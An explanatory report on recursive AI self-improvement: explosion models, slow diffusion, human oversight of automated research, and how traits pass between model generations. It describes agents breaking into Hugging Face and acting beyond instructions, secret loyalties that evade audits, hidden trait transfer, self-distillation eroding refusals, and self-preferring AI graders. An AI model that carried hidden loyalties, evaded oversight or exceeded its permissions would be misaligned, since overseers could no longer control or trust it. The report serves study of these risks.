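Ord thinks the time one round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, deserves more attention. With the values Chan and colleagues use, their equation gives infinite software quality after about 19 months if one keeps adding doublings. They acknowledge that such equations break down at that point. Ord shows that if improvement happens in separate rounds, software quality can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of the rounds approaches zero fast enough. This is impossible if every round takes at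 least some fixed minimum time, however much each round adds.

He considers such a minimum very likely, since even a superhuman researcher has to wait for chips to finish computing. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would first speed up as machines replaced people, then continue at a high but steady growth rate, and finally level off as it approached some limit.

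If each round of AI systems helping to build their successors took at least as long as a three-month training run, at most eight rounds would fit into a legislature's two-year term, but each could be a very large step. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that intermediate models do. A legislature could correct its rules after each small step, but if the steps were very large, the first serious mistake might do too much damage to repair.

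### Is the feedback strong enough today?

The 17-month calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research, which no company claims to have achieved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to create its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Hindustan Times. Respondents to a METR survey of August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, were more doubtful about a large acceleration. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (hardware and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. These answers are more than a year old and address a different question from Clark's.

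Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already enough to keep AI progress speeding up without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. They assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes AI software about 1 percent more efficient, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each added point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

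Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Compounded over 16 points, a 9 percent gain gives the fourfold productivity that Anthropic's staff later reported. A 15 percent gain would have multiplied productivity by more than nine.

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the true average may be lower than 9 percent. But an average over 16 points would not necessarily show a rise towards the end, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. They conclude that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself, but do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is compatible with their conclusion, because research can speed up considerably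 while still depending on a growing supply of chips and staff.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also avoids assuming full automation, and it separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of software quality combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute. More copies of a system do not help with a task that none of them can do. Tadepalli notes that the usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo one of the field's best researchers, which is implausible. But capability alone is not enough either, because a system that learns to do more tasks on the same chips has less compute for each.

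An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs within their uncertainty. That percentage is not a real-world probability, because the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

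The 49 percent figure is less useful than knowing how much it depends on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations produced an explosion when that rate was in its slowest fifth, but 85 percent did when it was in its fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues include it among the figures that companies could measure and share. Until companies do, legislators have to plan without knowing whether they have years or months.

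### What if deployment is slow?

Laboratories could work at ten times today's pace without hospitals, courts and banks doing the same. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds, which are invention of new methods such as language models, innovation that turns those methods into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products. They argue that in safety-critical and other consequential fields, diffusion lags decades behind what is technically possible, because organisations and regulations limit its speed. A model's exam results measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to its economic effects. Narayanan's slides of the same title describe a "big gap between models and products". If this is right, an intelligence explosion inside a few companies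 would still leave institutions plenty of time to decide how society uses the results.

Good evidence supports slow diffusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues also think progress is more likely to accelerate only in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics. In that case, AI might solve famous mathematical problems while most office work changes little.

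The argument that institutions can keep pace is convincing for decisions about where to use AI. A hospital considering an AI system has to test it, settle who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures. This takes years, and a legislature can step in at any point. Such decisions stay open even after a laboratory builds a better model.

Slow adoption does much less to delay new models when a product is already in use. Once a hospital or benefits office has connected its software to a company's model, the company can replace the model with its successor overnight. Most of the slow work of adoption happens only once, so later models can reach the same offices almost as fast as the company produces them. An institution could still insist on testing every new version, but it would have to do so more and more often. A court might not hear its first case about a model until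 after the company has withdrawn it.

The argument does not apply to systems that companies use for their own research. As Chan and colleagues point out, companies use their newest systems internally first, and much of the automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. If a company lets a model design its successor, that decision can shape later models without any customer adopting anything. Harm can also spread without adoption. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use them.

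Slow diffusion can even make some dangers worse. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In computer security, AI can help both attackers and defenders, but organisations may still need time to approve and install a fix.

Chan and colleagues want governments to use AI to respond faster, provided they can do so safely. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect government ministries to adopt AI slowly, often for good reasons. If they are right that AI spreads slowly, legislators will have more time to regulate AI in hospitals and banks, but they will have to oversee laboratories whose research is accelerating rapidly with much the same staff and procedures as today.

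## Can people oversee research they no longer do themselves?

People at AI companies still decide which results to trust and which models to release. To decide well, they need to understand the research, and researchers have mostly gained that understanding by doing it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of overseeing automated work in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), when computers were taking over control of industrial plants and aircraft. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises and the less they know about what it is currently doing. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and someone has to step in.

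If people stop doing AI research themselves, a later parliament may find no advisers who understand the models it has to decide about. This could happen because nobody reads the research, because people read it without understanding it, or because the people who could teach others to do it are gone.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-generated work for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. How much it gets depends partly on capacity, which includes expertise, working time and monitoring tools. But a company can have the capacity and not use it, because checking costs money and delays releases.

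Automation can reduce people's capacity to oversee research. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that lets them spot mistakes. Some results may also become too difficult for them to follow. Meanwhile, the need for oversight grows because agents produce more code and experiments per day than people did, and may make more errors. If progress speeds up, each decision about the next model also matters more.

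The gap can also narrow. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, and better systems may make fewer mistakes than people do. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages. Programmers used to write instructions close to those the machine carries out. Now a compiler produces those instructions, and few people read them. Software has still become more complex, and it does roughly what programmers intend.

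This is a good reason to think that researchers could stop reading code without losing control of it, but the argument depends on compilers being reliable. A compiler follows fixed rules and rarely has bugs, whereas an agent has to guess whatever its instructions leave out. Piper (2026) points out in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that agents have also acted well outside what anyone asked of them in real incidents. Until agents are about as dependable as compilers, someone or something still has to check their work.

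### Work that nobody reads

Suppose an engineer spends two hours a day reviewing code and can carefully read 500 changed lines in that time. If a colleague writes 500 lines a day, the engineer reads all of them. If the colleague's output then rises eightfold to 4,000 lines a day, as the typical Anthropic engineer's output has risen, the engineer reads only one eighth of them.

Agents now do much of the writing, so the engineer could spend more time reading. But at the same speed, reading everything would take 16 hours a day. If output had only tripled, it would take six. In an article published by O'Reilly, an Anthropic product lead describes a roughly threefold rise over the past year and says that reviewing the code is already the main constraint. So people could keep up with a moderate increase if their employer let them spend most of the day reading, but not with an eightfold one.

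These reading speeds are assumptions. Not every line needs the same care, so a team can concentrate on the code that controls safety tests and skim the rest. But someone has to know which code that is, and an error in a file that seems unimportant can still affect an experiment.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code review in open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the second quarter of 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 percent for changes without.

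If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 36 to 46 percent as many comments as before, the total number of comments is about the same or slightly higher. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate, but it suggests that reviewers are working about as hard as before while covering almost three times as much code.

Fewer comments could also mean that the code is cleaner, or that an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious points. Formal approval has held up better than commenting. For changes without detected AI use, the share reviewed by at least one other person stayed at about 80 percent. The share was much lower for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, at times under 30 percent. Frontier companies don't publish comparable figures, so it is unclear whether their reviewers are under more or less pressure.

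Reading code is also only part of overseeing an agent that plans and runs experiments. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how the developers of the model of that name worked with agents while building it. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks. The developers reported that people still made the final choice in 85.5 percent of decisions about methods and 93.4 percent of decisions about goals. But each choice now rested on more agent work than one person could closely inspect. Many researchers had also switched off permission requests so that long runs would not stall. The developers admit that the limits on the agents' authority came from convenience rather than a deliberate decision.

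### Reading without understanding

People who read everything can still miss something important. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one agent action after another stop paying attention to them. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on research in fields such as aviation, medicine and software, and it contains no experiment on AI researchers. The paper also suggests that the problem could make itself worse. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the training will reward work that is easy to approve without careful checking. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how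 often it happens.

There is better evidence for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, and no patient's health was at stake. We therefore can't infer how large the drop would be in hospitals, let alone AI companies. But it is worrying that long experience offered only partial protection.

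Training may not be enough either. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who saw deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly when the same wrong advice seemed to come from a human expert. The problem may therefore be how people take advice in general. Research leaders have always had to trust their colleagues to some extent, but those colleagues could not produce work as fast as agents do.

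In the experiment closest to AI research, Shen and Tamkin (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, randomly gave some developers AI help while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. The help impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average. Reading and debugging are the skills a reviewer needs most. But the sample was small, and although the experiment shows that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, it did not test whether experts lose skills they already have.

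### Does skill fade?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 people, that tested what happens when AI help suddenly disappears. In the first, people recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 available beside the questions. Everyone then had to solve three more problems without it. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for the others, and skipped questions more often.

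The first trial probably exaggerated the difference. It excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, but a weak participant could pass that threshold by copying the AI's answers. The second trial tested participants beforehand to avoid this, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71 against 77 percent). The difference in skipped questions was no longer statistically significant.

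The participants had missed some practice and may have got used to receiving answers immediately, but sessions of about a quarter of an hour were too short for them to forget how to do fractions. In the second trial, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about as many as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an earlier trial in high-school mathematics, which also found that a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI caused. The paper cautions that such results do not establish lasting skill loss, and cites another study that found no later decline.

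*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar study with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not, though participants had again chosen whether to ask for help. People's scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do alone, so a manager who sees only assisted work could easily overestimate how well staff could take over.

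The best evidence about skill loss among experts comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop.

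A more recent Norwegian trial did not find this effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent after it was withdrawn, not a significant difference. The odds of finding one after AI use were 0.93 times those before (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted for differences between patients. The corresponding odds ratio for adenomas in the Polish study, which was adjusted for other factors, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The two intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss. Together they suggest that experts do not inevitably lose a well-practised skill within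 months.

It is hard to say what the endoscopy result means for AI research. The endoscopists still moved the instrument and examined the bowel themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. A researcher who hands a whole experiment to an agent stops practising most of the task, so their skill could fade more. They may also get better at planning and comparing experiments, which could matter more for oversight than the ability to write code. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of these effects on AI researchers.

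### Who could train a replacement?

Many of the people who now supervise agents learned to write code and run experiments before agents could do that work. Bainbridge saw the same pattern in automated plants, where former manual operators had skills that later operators would never acquire. A system can therefore look easier to oversee under its first supervisors than it will be for the next generation.

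Experience of doing research helps people oversee it. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, experts who knew the questions from their own research judged the agents' faults more severely than AI reviewers did. People who had only ever supervised agents might not have noticed how serious those faults were. Some researchers already work less closely with code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. Both could probably return to working directly with code, but someone who had never learned would need someone to teach them.

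This loss would be slow and easy to miss. If a tenth of the experienced researchers left each year and nobody trained replacements, 59 percent would remain after five years and 35 percent after ten. The company might notice little, because its agents would keep producing results. A government could still order people to take over a line of research, but few would be able to do it.

Even skilled people may not be able to do the same work without AI. Participants in the Atria Dawn project said 151 of 455 completed tasks, about a third, would have been infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources. These are their own estimates, and a larger team with more time might have completed some of these tasks. But if research projects grow to a size that only agents can handle, keeping a few human experts will not be enough to continue them without AI.

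Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do their underlying tasks without AI, and that companies rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Airlines similarly make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Unassisted work would slow research somewhat, but it would also show a company early whether its people could still take over.

### AI as the reviewer

People could have AI check work they don't read themselves. Anthropic tested this on its own past mistakes and estimated that if Claude had automatically checked every code change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. That would have been an improvement, because the skilled engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms Claude would have raised, which matters because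 engineers who see too many may start to ignore them.

According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involves an AI agent. Adding more agents can also improve a review. Anthropic's product team compared how many bugs Claude found with different numbers of reviewing agents and chose the most thorough version.

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, 20 percent still get past both. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between, as do a model and its close successor. *Atria Dawn* warns that agents can share blind spots, so using more of them may not broaden the search much. Anthropic's test was also easier in this respect, since the bugs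 were in code that people had written.

Human reviewers may also become less independent. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. A programmer who sees that an AI reviewer has found no problems might likewise look less carefully. AI review would then catch some errors but make people worse at finding the rest.

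People could entirely lose the ability to inspect the work themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who says that staff now have to ask one copy of the Astra model to read the output of another. A person can still ask questions, but has little way to tell whether the answers are right. Using another company's model would help somewhat. So would planting known errors in the work to see who finds them, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for human overseers, but this only tests for mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

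### Examining the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check directly whether anyone understands the research. Independent auditors would work inside a company for months and pick individual pieces of research to examine, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would study the material, then call in the people responsible at short notice, leaving them little time to cram.

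The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The researchers explain what they did, why, and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the auditors' questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can explain each important part. The auditors try to find out what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since.

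If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team had filled the gap. Repeated failures would suspend a whole unit's right to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, because punishment would give them more reason to hide what they don't understand.

The auditors could check only a sample of the research. If a share f of all projects would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. At 5 percent, the same chance would take 90 audits. A single failure in 17 audits would not show that the problem is widespread, because the chance of finding at least one is 58 percent even at the 5 percent rate. The number of failures is more informative, since auditors would expect about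 four in 17 at the higher rate and about one at the lower.

No frontier company has yet tried these audits, and their inventors acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. The auditors would need to be as expert as the researchers they examine, so they would become scarce for the same reasons. A team could also pass because one person understands the work, and then lose that person. The proposal allows about two months to rebuild the knowledge of an important system before further work on it must stop, and that may be too short if nobody else has practised the work.

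The audits also leave out much of what the public might later want to know. They don't require researchers to explain why trained models behave as they do, because nobody can fully explain it. A team could account for every dataset and design decision and pass the audit without knowing what the new model had picked up from the older models that produced its training data.

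## Can an AI system pass on traits that nobody chose?

Developers write down how a new model should behave, but every trained model also has habits that no document describes. Some are harmless, such as an overused phrase. Others are failures of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers or users intend. If the model helps build its successor, the successor could end up with either kind of habit without anyone choosing it. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones.

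A model can influence its successor by generating training data, scoring answers, building practice environments, drafting the rules for training or choosing which experiments to run. Experiments have shown that generated data can carry hidden traits, and several studies have found bias in AI scoring. The evidence on environments, rules and the choice of experiments is mostly indirect.

### A preference for owls

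In July 2025, a team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le of Anthropic described an effect they call subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. They were studying distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, often because the student is cheaper to run.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to owls, then fine-tuned (further trained) a "student" copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. A control student, trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 without the preference, named the owl 12 percent of the time. Since both students were trained on numbers,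 the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

The team also tried a teacher with harmful tendencies. Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados* reports that its students still encouraged crime and violence after the team removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The likely explanation is that a model uses the same weights for everything it does. Whatever makes the teacher favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. If a student starts from the same weights and learns to write the same numbers, its weights tend to move towards the teacher's, and it picks up the preference for owls. The original study included a mathematical argument that this happens under certain conditions, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) explains. A student with different starting weights can learn to write the same numbers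 without its weights moving towards the teacher's.

In the original experiments, the transfer usually worked only if teacher and student shared a base model, the pretrained model from which developers make finished versions. An update to an existing product often uses the same base model as the version before it, but a new generation trained from scratch usually does not. Hidden traits should therefore pass more easily between versions of one model than between generations.

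### Replications and limits

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the effect on smaller models with public weights. They fine-tuned students on 10,000 filtered number sequences per trait, and found the effect for animals and a stronger one for politicians. One control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student whose teacher favoured him did so in about 78 percent. People would have had little chance of spotting the trait in the data. For a teacher that preferred pandas, even a statistical classifier could barely tell its numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

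But the effect was uneven. Students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

Whether a trait passes on may also depend on how developers fine-tune the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, a method that uses relatively little compute because it trains a small addition to a model without changing its original weights. Traits passed on best when this addition was of medium size, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights. The prompt also mattered: one student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when given the background instructions used in training, but in only 13 percent without them, close to the 9 percent of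 an untrained model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contradicts part of this. It reports transfer in a small model when all its weights were trained, and between models with different starting weights and architectures. It used base models, while Nief and colleagues used finished chat models, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found transfer between model families, but it was much weaker than transfer within a family. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats, another Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama model did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

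Real training data contain far more prose than random numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases of ordinary text and found strong transmission for two of five animal preferences, despite aggressive filtering. The experiments show that developers cannot rely on removing every mention of a trait from generated data to stop the trait from passing on. It is unknown whether a tendency to deceive would pass on as easily as a preference for dolphins. Frontier companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether the effect occurs in their models.

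### When a model learns from itself

Subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, by Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), a bad trait emerged in models that had behaved safely. The researchers gave each model 20 harmful requests, all of which it at first refused or answered safely. They added an innocent remark, such as "Excellent", to each request and trained the model to give the same answers without the remark. They then repeated this with the updated model.

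After several rounds, they tested the models on other harmful requests. Qwen3 14B complied with 97 percent of them, up from 31 percent, and Phi-4 14B with 94 percent, up from 26 percent. A simulated user who praised the model's refusals had a smaller effect, raising Qwen's compliance to as much as 64 percent. The control remark, "Do not help with my request", did not make the models less safe. The researchers suspect that an innocent remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that each round amplifies the change. Safety training seems to depend heavily on those first few words.

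These figures come from the rounds in which the models behaved worst before their answers became nonsense. Harmless prompts caused the problem when the researchers specially selected them, but not when they were chosen at random. The effect grew with model size up to the largest model, which had 32 billion weights and is small by frontier standards. A developer who tested for refusals after each round would have noticed the decline, so a similar decline in something that nobody tests is a more worrying possibility.

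### AI graders

Reinforcement learning trains a successor to produce answers that score highly. If an AI grader gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, the successor will probably become more like the grader, even if the company's rules call for something else.

Such a bias is hard to tell from good judgement, because a model that ranks its own answers highly may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse the two. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how other models rank the same answer. Every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias, so the judges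 were mostly responding to something in the answers themselves.

Usually, though, the grader and the successor are relatives rather than the same model, and the evidence on whether models favour their relatives is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found a preference for the judge's own answers in every case. Among models based on Qwen, the judge also preferred its relative in nine of 12 pairings. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 percent, while a Qwen judge marked its relative down by 2.8 percent. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of family preference, except perhaps when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

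None of these studies trained a successor with a biased grader, so the effect on later models is an inference. The effect would matter more if each new model graded the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes a grader with a fixed bias from "evaluator drift", in which the standard changes. Developers can measure a fixed bias once and correct for it, but if the standard drifts, they have to compare every new grader with human judgement. That comparison becomes harder if fewer people understand the work.

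### Environments, rules and experiments

A model that builds its successor's practice environments influences which behavior is rewarded. Suppose it writes programming exercises with careless tests that a program can pass without solving the problem. The successor would learn to look for such shortcuts and might do so elsewhere, even though the older model had no such aim. It is conjecture that models would pass on traits this way. Careless tests are at least easier to inspect than a preference for owls in a list of numbers, because people can read the tests and run them. But this would take time, because AI tools can produce a very large number of environments.

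The closest evidence on rules comes from *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, in which Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) put a short statement of values into the instructions of agents that repeatedly improved their own work. A statement favouring openness to change raised the agents' scores on new data, while one favouring conservation lowered them below the scores of agents given no values. The agents' programs also differed in size, complexity and approach. When the agents could revise their values, the differences in performance narrowed. The statements were instructions rather than part of training, so the study shows only that a few sentences can affect a lot of later work. People would have good reason to read such sentences closely if a model drafted them for its successor.

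Training text that expresses no values may still affect how a model would configure its successor. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to, such as its weights, its goal or its family of models. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. The researchers then described a situation in which the model had built its own successor and could decide how to configure it. The original models chose a successor that follows its operator in 96 percent of cases. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41 to 46 percent of cases, and chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves about as often.

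The models chose options in a hypothetical story and had no real successor to configure. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. Their results are weak evidence of how a deployed model would act, but they suggest that a harmless-looking definition in a constitution could have consequences its drafters did not intend.

The choice of experiments matters because developers can only pick from the versions of a successor that somebody has tried. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct faults in other models. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach from the research literature. This may well have been sensible,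 but if agents ignore an approach, people will have no results by which to judge it.

### Fifty generations

Small risks can add up over many generations. Suppose each generation has a 0.99 probability of keeping a desired property, such as honesty about its own mistakes. The probability that the property survives fifty generations is then 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If a check catches and repairs half of the failures, the risk per generation falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, and the probability of survival rises to 0.995^50, or about 0.78. Fifty successive three-month training runs would take twelve and a half years, though smaller updates could happen much faster.

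Both results assume that each generation has the same risk whatever happened before, and that a lost property never returns. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the true risk.

| Assumption | Chance that the fiftieth generation has the property |
|---|---|
| Each generation has a 1% risk of losing it | 0.61 |
| A check also catches and repairs half of the losses | 0.78 |
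| The risk starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per generation | 0.17 |
| Half of all model lines have a 2% risk, the others none | 0.68 |
| The risk is 1%, but each later generation has a 10% chance of regaining a lost property | 0.91 |

The risk could rise if small changes accumulate, as they did when Abdel Sadek and colleagues retrained models on their own answers. A model that has become slightly less honest may also be worse at checking its successor for honesty. The check would then fail when developers most need it, and the figure of 0.78 would be too optimistic.

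The simple calculation could also be too pessimistic. If the risk depends mainly on the training method, lines of systems trained with a sound method may keep the property indefinitely, and a long run of successes is evidence that the method is sound. People can also restore a property that an earlier generation lost, if they notice the loss and still know what they wanted.

### Secret loyalties

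Someone could also plant a trait on purpose and hide it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an objective in a model that favours a specific actor, or that actor's goals, and becomes active only under a private condition. The actor could be a person, a company or a government. The model may seem normal when the condition is absent, so ordinary tests could easily miss the loyalty.

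If such a model helped build its successor, it could in principle pass the loyalty on through the data, scores or other work it contributes. The successor's operators might then have full authority over a system that would serve someone else at a critical moment, such as an attempt to seize power. Replacing the original model would not remove the loyalty from its successor, and after a few generations it could be hard to tell who had planted it.

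None of the experiments above shows a model passing on a secret loyalty. The research on subliminal learning suggests that filtering the data might not prevent this. But transfer has depended so heavily on the prompt and the training method that a loyalty with a narrow trigger could easily fail to transfer. Developers should still take the possibility seriously, because even one successful transfer could do great harm.

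### Successors that are better than their makers

A model can also pass on good traits, and its student might hold them more firmly than it does. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) observes that developers usually add values only after a model has learned from vast amounts of raw text. Such a model may still behave well in a protected setting where nobody provokes it. In that setting, it could rewrite the training text for a student model, which would then learn values and knowledge together from the start. This proposal is untested, and subliminal learning is a reason for caution because the rewritten text might also carry the teacher's hidden faults.

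Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that AI systems can improve the alignment of other models. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, and assigned five agents to each. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and read about each other's results. A separate program scored every trained model and rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains largely held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

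The best automated methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers made proposals for. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150.

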